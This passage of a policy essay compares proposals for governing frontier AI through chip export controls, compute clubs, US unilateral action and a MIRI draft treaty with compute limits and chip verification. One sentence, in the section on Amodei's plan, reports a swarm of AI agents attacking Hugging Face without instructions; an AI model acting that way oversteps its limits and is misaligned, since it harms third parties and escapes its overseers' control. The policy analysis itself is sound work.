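In the third phase, members would require security features on the chips. A chip could prove its rough location by answering a coded message, since the time the answer takes limits how far away it can be. A chip in China would answer tens of milliseconds later than one in Europe, because light travels only 300 metres in a microsecond. Belfield understates this delay as a few microseconds, which would be much harder to detect. A smuggler could slow the answer down but not make it arrive sooner than light allows. Other features could limit how many chips work together, or make a chip stop working unless it regularly received a signed permit. Belfield admits that such features need years of engineering.

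Members would wait until the fourth phase to withhold chips from states that stay outside the agency. Belfield's main target is the "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers with lax rules as a tax haven attracts money. He expects states with strict rules to refuse to supply chips to such a country, because a haven would undercut their safety and their companies.

The order of the phases makes the plan easier to start. Governments that want better export controls have reason to build the registry, the audits and the chip features whatever they think of AI regulation, and they can decide on AI rules later. But nothing in the first three phases commits them to the fourth, so they could end up with much stricter export controls and no rule on frontier AI.

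The penalty would have to hurt a state that already owned many chips. Belfield argues that it would, because chips go out of date within years or even months, so a developer that wants to stay at the frontier must keep buying new ones.

The agency's inspections would also expand gradually. At first, officials would compare companies' published safety promises with their conduct. Later, they could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre, and a late reply would suggest that the chip was busy with an undeclared training run. The inspector would learn nothing about the work itself. On-site visits would come last. Belfield notes that the IAEA had no model agreement on inspections for its first thirteen years, and that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

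The agency could in principle include China, but Belfield thinks one made up of American allies is more likely, given the rivalry between the two powers, China's objections to the chip controls and the fear of Chinese espionage. He acknowledges that the scheme would encourage smuggling and domestic chipmaking, although in 2024 he judged that the smuggling was small in scale. Other countries could resent it as they resent the NPT, for dividing states into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many chips and did not have effective frontier AI regulation. On China, he replies that his agreement would offer it a way to regain access to chips, which the existing controls do not.

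Belfield also proposes a larger benefit for allies that have no frontier developers. The United States, its allies and the leading companies would build a joint frontier AI project, sharing costs and access as several countries did with the F-35 fighter. He rates such a project better than private or purely national ones on legitimacy, safety and the risk of misuse, but considers it the least feasible of the three.

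### Certifying countries

Trager and his colleagues proposed a lighter form of inspection, in which an International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions and leave each state to regulate its own firms. They borrowed the idea from FATF and the United Nations agencies for civil aviation and shipping. In aviation, international auditors check whether a country's authorities supervise its airlines properly, and other countries can refuse its aircraft if they don't.

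Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified states. They could also stop exporting specialised AI hardware to those states. Trager and his colleagues suggest making both policies a condition of certification, so a state that kept trading with uncertified states would risk losing its own certification. Belfield contrasts his own plan with theirs partly because the aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering bodies have no non-proliferation treaty behind them. He is right about those bodies, but the contrast is weaker for the proposal itself, which provides for controls on hardware.

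Certification has an advantage over the other two plans when an outsider can make its own chips. A ban on selling chips to such a country would do little, but a ban on importing its goods would still hurt. But an import ban is harder to run. A customs officer can recognise an AI chip, but cannot tell from a gearbox whether an engineer used an uncertified AI system to design it. Auditing governments is less intrusive than auditing data centres, but a government that had good laws and chose not to enforce them against a favoured company might pass an audit.

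### Why voluntary agreements stay small

All three plans penalise outsiders, and economists who study environmental treaties have a theory of why that matters. No world government can force a state to sign a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would be better off leaving and no outsider would be better off joining. Scott Barrett worked out the implications in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994).

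As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there are ten identical states. A state that restricts frontier AI loses 100, but its restriction makes each of the ten, including itself, safer by an amount worth 30. If all ten restrict, each gains 300 and loses 100, so each is 200 better off. A state that restricts alone loses 100 and gains only 30.

Four states could still agree. Each would gain 4 × 30 = 120 and lose 100, leaving it 20 better off. If one left, the other three would each gain only 90 and lose 100, so they would abandon the agreement too, and the state that left first would lose its 20. All four therefore stay. A fifth state would not join, because it gets 120 by staying out and would get only 150 − 100 = 50 by joining. The agreement stops at four members, and the six states outside it each end up with 120, compared with 20 for each member.

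Barrett found that an agreement of this kind can keep many members only when full cooperation would achieve little more than no cooperation. The example fits this finding. If each restriction is worth 12 to every state, an agreement needs nine members before they gain more than they give up (9 × 12 = 108), and nine will join. Yet even if all ten states restricted, each would be only 20 better off than if none did.

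William Nordhaus applied the theory to carbon emissions in *Climate Clubs* (2015). He defined a club as a voluntary group whose members share the cost of producing something that benefits them all and can exclude or penalise outsiders at little cost to themselves. Members of his climate club would adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model, agreements without penalties shrank to almost nothing, but a small tariff produced a large, stable club that cut emissions deeply.

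In the ten-state example, suppose that outsiders pay a penalty of 80. The fifth state would now get 120 − 80 = 40 outside the club and 50 inside, so it joins. The sixth would get 70 outside and 80 inside, so it joins too, and so on until all ten are members and each is 200 better off. At that point nobody pays the penalty. Any penalty above 70 has this effect, because a state's own restriction leaves it 70 worse off after counting the benefit it gets back.

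### The condition for joining

For a chip club, a state will join if

own safety gain + shared benefits + (value of club chips − value of substitutes) > cost of restriction

The safety gain includes only the added safety that the state itself gets from its own restriction. The substitutes are the computing power it could get as an outsider, including smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and chips it makes itself. Of O'Keefe's three commitments, safety regulation creates the cost and the safety gain, benefit-sharing adds the second term, and denial of chips adds the third.

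With the invented numbers, a state that gains 30 in safety and gives up 100 by joining will join if the club's chips are worth 80 more to it than the substitutes (30 + 80 > 100). If the substitutes improve and the gap shrinks to 60, it stays out, but an offer of shared benefits worth 20 would bring it back in. The club can therefore partly make up for weak controls by sharing more benefits, and it can share less if its controls are strong.

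The chips count in the inequality only if joining restores access to them, and the 2023 controls do not meet this condition. A government may also have more to lose than revenue. If it expects AI to decide its military position, it will weigh the risk of falling behind a rival that has not signed, and that risk could outweigh anything the club offers. Climate policy has no close parallel to this risk, because a country that burns coal while others stop saves money but does not gain a weapon.

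### The same restriction, with and without the chips

An example, again with invented numbers, helps show how a club affects leakage. Suppose that all the frontier developers in question work in one country, and that its new law stops 100 units of training there. The other club members have few frontier developers but make chips and tools.

If the country acts alone, its developers move 50 units of training to countries without the law. They can easily find hardware there because the chips they no longer buy at home are sold elsewhere. When supply is short, as it was in 2026, other buyers will take those chips at once. Foreign rivals, with new investors and researchers, add another 15 units. Leakage is (50 + 15) ÷ 100, or 65%.

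If a club refuses to sell chips to countries without the same law, only 5 of the 50 units move, using hoarded, smuggled or rented chips. Rivals that can no longer import chips spend more on making their own and add 20 units. If the club also withholds chipmaking tools, the rivals' factories can't expand as fast, and they add 5 units instead of 20.

| Units of training | One state alone | Club withholding chips | Club withholding chips and tools |
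|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at home | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Moved abroad by developers | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Added by foreign rivals | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Leakage | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Fall in the world total | 35 | 75 | 90 |

The result depends heavily on how many chips get past the controls. If 30 of the 50 units moved despite the club, leakage would be 35% with both chips and tools withheld. A club that withheld only chips would do better than one state acting alone as long as fewer than 45 of the 50 units moved. These figures would also change over time, since a rival that adds 5 units in the first year might add many more once it learns to build its own tools.

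Withholding chips also divides the leaked computing power between two groups. If a frontier training run takes 10 units, the leaked total in the last column is enough for one run. But half of it belongs to developers who moved and half to foreign rivals, so neither group could do the run without the other's share.

### Where the climate comparison fails

Nordhaus's climate club puts a tariff on non-members' products, while a chip club withholds an input they need to train AI. The tariff works only if it persuades a government to change its policy, because a country that accepts the tariff can keep burning as much coal as before. Withholding chips forces a country to train less even if its government never changes its policy. In the leakage example, the club cut relocation from 50 units to 5 without adding any members.

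A chip club can also start smaller than a tariff club, because a tariff hurts in proportion to the size of the market behind it. If each member's tariff costs an outsider 10 in the ten-state example, four members would impose a penalty of 40, well short of the 70 that changes the decision, and the club would need eight members before others wanted to join. Three or four states that control a chokepoint can impose nearly the whole penalty from the first day. But a chip club could lose most of its power if the Netherlands or Taiwan left, while a tariff club would lose only the departing member's market.

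The cost of the penalty also falls on different people. Nordhaus wanted excluding outsiders to cost members little, and a country that imposes a tariff at least collects the revenue. A country that refuses to sell chips or tools gives up sales. The companies that lose the most could be Dutch, Japanese, Taiwanese or South Korean, while the limits on frontier AI would fall mainly on American developers. O'Keefe's benefit-sharing is aimed at poorer countries, so a working club would probably also need to compensate its own suppliers.

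The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, is a closer precedent for a chip club than a carbon tariff is. It bars members from trading in those chemicals with non-members, so a country without its own factories risked losing its supply if it stayed out. Barrett gave these trade provisions much of the credit for the treaty's near-universal membership. But the Protocol's members wanted every country to switch to substitutes, because that would protect the ozone layer. An outsider that finds a substitute for the chip club's products escapes its rules. Withholding chips encourages outsiders to look for substitutes, so the club's penalty will probably weaken over time, which a tariff need not do.

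### Amodei's plan to slow down behind a lead

Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, is also a prominent advocate of chip denial. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called on developers to slow the growth in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. His new reasons were that AI was speeding up the development of its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without instructions, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it making AI systems behave as intended.

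Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do on its own. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that parts of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

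Amodei also wants to strictly deny chips to China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes him asking Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", and reports that he also wanted action against smuggling and remote use of data centres outside China. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" and to stop unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of a better one.

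The lead limits how far the democracies can slow down. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei acknowledges this constraint, and according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese developers are 12 months behind and keep their normal pace while the democracies slow to half of theirs. The gap closes by half a month every month and is gone after 24 months. If chip controls hold China to three-quarters of its normal pace, the gap closes by a quarter of a month every month and lasts 48 months. The controls would double the time available for safety work, provided that computing power limits progress as much as the example assumes.

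Anthropic believes the allies have such an advantage. In a paper on competition with China up to 2028, it describes the democracies' lead in compute as substantial, calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models, and says the main task is to avoid "squandering our advantage". The company competes with Chinese developers and would profit if they had fewer chips, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

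Amodei's plan lacks the entry condition that makes a club. O'Keefe and Belfield would let a state earn access to chips by regulating AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes his third step as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". On that wording, China could accept every safety rule and still get no chips. Denying it chips would slow it down but give it no reason to restrict its own developers. China's commerce ministry criticised the September essay, and Stan's headline summarises its reply as accusing Amodei of working from a Cold War script.

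Amodei came closer to the club idea in an essay earlier in the year, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and deny adversaries access, according to The Decoder. The sequel also proposes American laws that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

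Others see pressure on China as a bargaining tool. Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten throttling and to give it up in exchange for a deal that binds both sides. In the terms of the inequality, a threat to throttle chips would raise the cost of staying outside, but it could work only if China believed that the throttling would end when it signed.

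### What O'Keefe leaves unsolved

O'Keefe ends his proposal with a list of problems he has not solved, several of which concern the nuclear comparison that gives the proposal its name. Highly enriched uranium has few uses, whereas AI chips have many harmless and valuable ones. A club that denies chips to a country therefore also denies them to its hospitals and universities, a harm that the nuclear regime mostly avoids. Nuclear inspection took decades to develop, and inspectors would need new methods for data centres.

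He does not know whether members could monitor and enforce the rules at a cost that they and their citizens would accept. Hardware on the chips might verify how someone has used them without revealing much else, but nobody has shown that it would withstand a determined, well-funded government.

The plan works best if private companies develop most frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith. O'Keefe sees reasons to doubt both. A government may commission or build frontier systems itself for national security, and would be harder to hold to the rules than a company. A government that builds none may still go easy on its leading companies.

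Money is another weak point, since arms-control bodies have often struggled for funding and this one would need a large budget. O'Keefe also says "we are far from understanding" what a fair and attractive benefit-sharing system would look like. Some governments in the Global South feel that the IAEA's programmes have fallen short of their promises, and China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

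Whether to admit non-democracies is largely a question about China. O'Keefe wants the United States to promote democratic uses of AI, but he thinks democracies and non-democracies share the risks, and he notes that China is trying to build a chip industry that needs no foreign suppliers. If it succeeds, he writes, the club would be seriously weakened unless it admitted China. But by then the club's chips would be worth less to China, so the allies would have less to offer in exchange for limits on Chinese AI.

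## The case for one country acting alone

A club of allies takes years to negotiate and can fail if one essential member leaves. The United States may not need one. American companies own the leading AI developers, most of the world's AI chips are in American data centres, and American export rules already cover goods made in foreign factories. No other country has all of these advantages, so the case for acting alone applies mostly to the United States.

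### Most of the frontier is under American law

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how much compute five of the top developers were using in December 2025. It measures compute in H100 equivalents, where one equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100. American companies own all five developers, though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

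| Developer | Compute in use (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, puts the world total at 17.1 million, so these five developers were using roughly a third of it.

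The chips are mostly in the United States too. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. An earlier Epoch AI count of large clusters, as of May 2025, put the US share at about three-quarters and China's at 15%. The two counts use different data, so they don't show that China's share has fallen.

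Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from these companies and others, so an American regulator could check their reports about training runs against their cloud providers' records. A US law limiting training runs would bind all these companies without a treaty.

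### Rules that follow the chips abroad

A developer that moved abroad to escape a US law would still need chips, and the United States can restrict those too. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip using American tools, so under the foreign direct product rule the United States could block those chips from going to a country that attracted developers with lax rules, whether or not Taiwan agreed.

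American rules now also cover some chips already abroad. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that since 19 November 2026 exporters have needed a licence for certain shipments to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China. The operator of such a data centre can also need a licence if it starts using chips already on its site for a Chinese customer. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department license remote use of the chips directly.

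These measures target Chinese customers, but the United States could write a similar rule against anyone who hosts a training run that American law forbids. An American developer would then gain little by moving the run abroad.

### How long a lead lasts

Supporters of acting alone argue that a country with a lead can use some of it to make AI safer, even though slowing down at home gives foreign developers time to catch up. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) compares how much time different arrangements might provide for work on misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years, a lead secured by the United States government one to three years, and a single company's lead two to nine months.

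The time depends on how fast both sides move. Suppose the leader is L months ahead, measured in months of normal progress. It slows to a fraction s of its normal pace, while the follower moves at a fraction f of that pace. The lead shrinks by f − s every month, so

time until the lead is gone = L ÷ (f − s)

During that time the leader still makes some progress. The delay, or how much later it reaches a given capability than it otherwise would have, is

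delay = L × (1 − s) ÷ (f − s)

If the follower keeps its normal pace, f is 1, the two brackets cancel and the delay equals the lead. A leader that is 12 months ahead can stop for 12 months or go at half pace for 24, and gets 12 months of delay either way. If the follower's pace changes, the leader's choice matters:

| Follower's pace | Delay if the leader stops | Delay if the leader goes at half pace | How long half pace can last |
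|---|---|---|---|
| 125% of normal | 9.6 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| Normal | 12 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 75% of normal | 16 months | 24 months | 48 months |

The first row could describe a restriction that sends investors and researchers to the follower. In the last row, chip controls hold the follower back, as in the earlier example for Amodei's plan, and slowing down a little gains more time than stopping completely.

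The follower may also slow down when the leader does, because it learns from the leader's models and publications. If a quarter of its progress comes from copying, and that quarter slows in step with the leader, a 12-month lead allows the leader 16 months of delay. This is one of the better arguments for acting alone, but nobody knows how much of the follower's progress comes from copying.

A government would not want to use up its whole lead on a pause, and it can't measure the lead exactly. If it believed it was nine months ahead but was really five, a nine-month pause would leave it four months behind. Brookings, a Washington think tank, puts Chinese models "several months or more" behind American ones. On that estimate, the American lead may be closer to what Greenblatt expects a single company to have than to the one to three years he associates with government action.

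The government would then have to lengthen its lead before using it. Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, said that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. But most of that memory comes from South Korea, and the lithography machines that China lacks come from the Netherlands. Feith attributes much of the gap to "U.S. and allied export controls". So a long enough American lead depends partly on allies, although Washington can try to compel them to cooperate.

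### Speed and room to bargain

One government can act faster than several. Japan's controls on chipmaking tools took effect more than nine months after the US controls of October 2022, and the Dutch controls almost eleven months after. Bradford and colleagues expect the United States to keep choosing export controls run by the executive branch over large industrial programmes, because its legal and political institutions favour such controls.

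A president who acts alone can also change the terms during a negotiation, as opponents of the MATCH Act argue. The bill would require the Commerce Department to extend American controls to allied toolmakers if diplomacy failed and their governments had not adopted equivalent controls by a deadline. The conservative newsletter Amuse on X objects that the president already has most of the power he needs. Current law directs him to seek allied controls consistent with American ones "to the extent possible", so he can accept an offer that Congress did not foresee.

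In the newsletter's hypothetical example, the Dutch prime minister offers to stop servicing the best Dutch machines at several advanced Chinese plants immediately, and to let Washington verify this. In return, he wants case-by-case licensing to continue for some older factories. A US president might prefer this to a broader ban that takes much longer to hurt China. Under the MATCH Act, the president could accept the offer only if it passed the legal test of equivalence.

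The bill's supporters think a deadline would make the American threat more believable. Amuse on X replies that it would strengthen that threat but weaken every offer that depends on the president's discretion. If the Dutch knew the president could accept only equivalent controls, they would have more reason to lobby Congress, or to wait and see whether he enforced the law.

The newsletter's cases support both sides. The Dutch took over licensing of ASML's older immersion machines in September 2024, but only after Washington had imposed its own rule on them, which suggests that US pressure was largely responsible. A 2025 deal with China better shows the flexibility of acting alone. President Trump suspended for a year a rule that extended controls to affiliates of listed Chinese companies, and Beijing suspended its new controls on rare earths.

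That deal also shows why presidential discretion is a weak basis for limiting AI. A president who can tighten a control to gain leverage can also loosen it to get something else. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, and the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the resulting rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. He tied approval to a 25% fee, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Investors deciding whether to build a data centre beyond the reach of an American restriction would consider that the next deal might end the restriction.

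Congress was close to taking away some of this freedom in early December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban the sale of Blackwell processors to China for at least 18 months. Blackwell is the generation after the H200.

The United States may be slower to limit its own developers than to restrict exports. The president can tighten export controls under existing law, but a ban on domestic AI training would probably need new legislation. The FRONTIER Act, a House proposal for minimum safety standards, was still a draft in November 2026.

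### What an American law would miss

Foreign developers could keep training models if one country acted alone. Chinese companies produced 30 notable models in 2025, twice as many as the year before, while American companies produced 50, according to The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford's annual AI Index. The best American models led by less than three percentage points on performance. That gap can't be converted into months of lead, but it is small for a country that would be giving its rivals time to catch up.

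Chinese companies also have enough chips to continue training. If China has a tenth of the world's AI compute, it has about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, roughly what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. Many companies share that total, and today's largest runs need far more compute than GPT-4 did in 2023. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that one million H100 equivalents could support dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. An American law could stop most of the world's frontier training and still leave China able to train very large models.

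American companies' data centres abroad are a smaller problem, if Congress drafts the law well. About 18% of AI compute is in neither the United States nor China, and the American government has encouraged more of it. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report from CNAS, another Washington think tank, describes a deal with the United Arab Emirates for a five-gigawatt AI campus and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Even if each chip were only as powerful as an H100, one year's imports would equal about four-fifths of the compute that SpaceXAI was using in December 2025.

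A law that applied only to American territory would not cover an American developer's training runs at a data center abroad. Congress could instead regulate American companies wherever they train, as the October 2022 controls regulated American engineers who repaired foreign tools in China. But American inspectors would need the host government's permission to enter, and the law would not bind a foreign developer renting chips in the same data center.

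CNAS wants more such partnerships, with security safeguards, partly to keep other countries from turning to Chinese suppliers. Each partnership gives Washington some influence over the host country, because the host needs a steady supply of American chips. But each also creates another place where someone could do AI training that an American law had stopped.

### When Washington can compel its allies

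A foreign company will obey an American rule if losing American parts, software and customers would cost it more than losing the sales the rule forbids. ASML is vulnerable to this pressure because it needs American parts and expects China's share of its sales to fall from 29.1% in 2025 to about 20% in 2026, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026).

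But the United States needs ASML too. Amuse on X notes that Intel designed its coming 14A process for ASML's most advanced EUV machines, and that Elon Musk has thanked ASML for speeding up deliveries as Tesla equips a research chip plant in Texas. Cutting ASML off from American parts would delay those projects, so the Dutch may doubt that Washington would do it.

Washington would also need help to enforce the rule. American officials can demand records from a company in California, but in the Netherlands they depend on Dutch officials to inspect shipments and on ASML to disclose which machines its engineers repair. A government that thinks a rule is illegitimate has little reason to help. Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) quotes a Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson who, in a statement to Politico, called extraterritorial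 measures "unacceptable between partners". According to Amuse on X, the Dutch trade minister says his government will ask the American administration not to enforce the MATCH Act if it passes.

Compulsion also encourages foreign companies to stop using American parts. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, known as ITAR. Foreign manufacturers developed a supply chain without the United States and advertised "ITAR-free" satellites. A former congressman who voted for the measure uses this example in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) to argue against the MATCH Act and two other chip bills. Some parts of a chipmaking tool are probably much harder to replace than satellite components, so the same process might take longer. CNAS warns that relying too heavily on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage rival supply chains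 for AI.

Compulsion is therefore most likely to work in the short term, against a single company that can't yet replace what it buys from America. A lasting limit on frontier AI would need allied governments to inspect data centres and report violations for years, and threats are a poor way to get that help.

### What the Dutch could do alone

The Netherlands can also act alone in one way, by refusing export licences for EUV machines. Bradford and colleagues think this gives Europe great leverage.

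But the Dutch can only slow AI development by withholding chipmaking machines. None of the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates is Dutch, so a Dutch limit on training would stop little frontier work. Refusing to export machines would slow the construction of new chip factories without affecting the chips already in data centres. It would also reduce the supply of phone chips, since the same machines print both phone and AI chips.

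In principle, the Dutch government could allow exports of EUV machines only to countries that restricted frontier AI. That would cut off some of ASML's largest customers, and the United States could retaliate by withholding American parts for ASML's machines. A Dutch government that wanted limits on frontier AI would need to persuade the United States to adopt them.

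## The case for an agreement that includes China

An American law could bind most frontier developers, and allied chip controls could cut off the chip supply of many of the others. Neither could stop a Chinese developer from training on hardware it already owns or on chips made in China. How much this matters depends on the harm governments want to prevent.

### When one developer is enough

Some harms, such as AI-assisted fraud, grow with the amount of AI in use, so stopping 90% of the activity probably prevents most of the harm. But a single developer might build a system that it cannot control, or one that helps somebody make a pathogen, and the damage would cross borders. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that national rules may therefore fail to protect even the country that passes them.

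Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk, argue that a pause by the United States alone would be too short. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, it would last perhaps a couple of years. The researchers want a halt that could last decades, because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe.

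By the delay formula from the previous section, if the leader stops completely, the delay is the lead divided by the follower's pace. A club with a six-month lead would gain a year by holding China to half its normal pace, and two years by holding it to a quarter. Gaining twenty years would require holding China to 2.5% of its normal pace. Chinese developers would slow down somewhat anyway without new American models to copy, but probably not by that much.

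Chinese companies already have the chips to train very large models. DeepSeek-R1, which was near the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. An allied club could make the next such model slower and more expensive to develop, but could not forbid it.

This argument is weaker if a short delay is enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, and a club might provide that time. MIRI's researchers think safety research is too immature to count on that being enough. Much of the disagreement over whether to include China therefore depends on how long the safety work will take, which neither side can show.

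### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

Draft treaties that cap compute date back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Under MIRI's much more detailed draft, an executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would track chips and set detailed rules, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

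The limits apply to the total number of operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must submit its code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10²², no permission or report is necessary.
- Further training of a model that already exists is illegal above 10²³ operations.

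The ceiling is lower than the compute used to train many models that companies had already released. Scher and colleagues chose it because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Existing models have a separate limit because anyone can download the weights of many of them, and a treaty could not take those copies back.

The draft treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that this requirement falls to about a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run small enough to need no permission could match one that the treaty bans today. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The drafters recognise that the research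 ban may be the hardest part to accept. A club that controlled only chips and tools could not impose such a ban.

### Finding the chips

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into a declared facility and register its chips. It would also have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials certified their destruction. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a declared data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

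Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. Scher and colleagues calculate that this many chips, working at half their peak speed, would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The same arithmetic shows what larger hidden clusters could do:

| Hidden cluster | How hard it is to find, by Scher and colleagues' estimate | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
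|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | May be quite difficult | About 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 H100s | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | About 4 months |
| 100,000 H100s | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

These times are too short for the large clusters, because it is harder to keep that many chips busy on one job. Still, a thousand chips, worth about $31 million, could exceed the limit in under two weeks, and intelligence agencies might not find them. A limit of 10²⁶ would be much easier to police, but it would permit training runs a hundred times larger.

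In the declared facilities, inspectors would need to tell whether the chips were training a new model or only running an existing one. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, if the data centre cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. The MIRI draft therefore starts with inspectors who have physical access to the chips. Ansari thinks verification equipment does not have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is the standard nuclear inspectors use.

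Under the treaty, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, so by joining, China would regain access to the chips that American rules now deny it. But every transfer of chipmaking tools would need the consent of both the United States and China, even between two other members or within one. Beijing could block ASML from delivering an EUV machine to Intel, and Washington could block a delivery to SMIC. Allies that now control these tools, such as the Netherlands, could still refuse a sale but could no longer approve one alone.

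Taiwan is another complication because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. They suggest a similar arrangement for chip factories.

The draft treats any unauthorised training run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's purpose. Such a run triggers enforcement, even in a country outside the treaty. Members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. Gathering chips in known places would make them easier to disable.

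Such threats are believable against a small country but much less so against a nuclear power, and the United States and China would be enforcing the rules on each other. As drafted, the council approves surprise inspections and acts by consensus, which seems to let either country block an inspection of its own sites. Each would keep its own satellites and spies, and the main deterrent would be that the other side could resume training. The treaty might therefore not cover everything China did, even if China signed it.

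The draft has major drawbacks, and its authors list several. The United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and authoritarian governments could misuse the powers to monitor researchers and data centres. They also say the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

### Limits built into the chips

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) rely more on hardware in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would stop any training run above an agreed size. The paper mentions 10²⁵ operations, ten times MIRI's limit, as a possible starting ceiling, but does not commit to a number. Experts would revise the ceiling regularly, lowering it if a new model matched the best earlier scores with less compute.

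A registry would record each chip from production to its final user, and sellers would have to check who their customers were. The chips would refuse to run without a valid licence, or would count operations and halt at the cap, so no official would have to decide to enforce it. Regulators would audit supply chains and computing logs for evasion, and would respond by seizing chips and fining data centres. The paper compares this system with income tax, which employers withhold from wages before auditors look for people who underpaid. Governments could also limit how many chips factories make.

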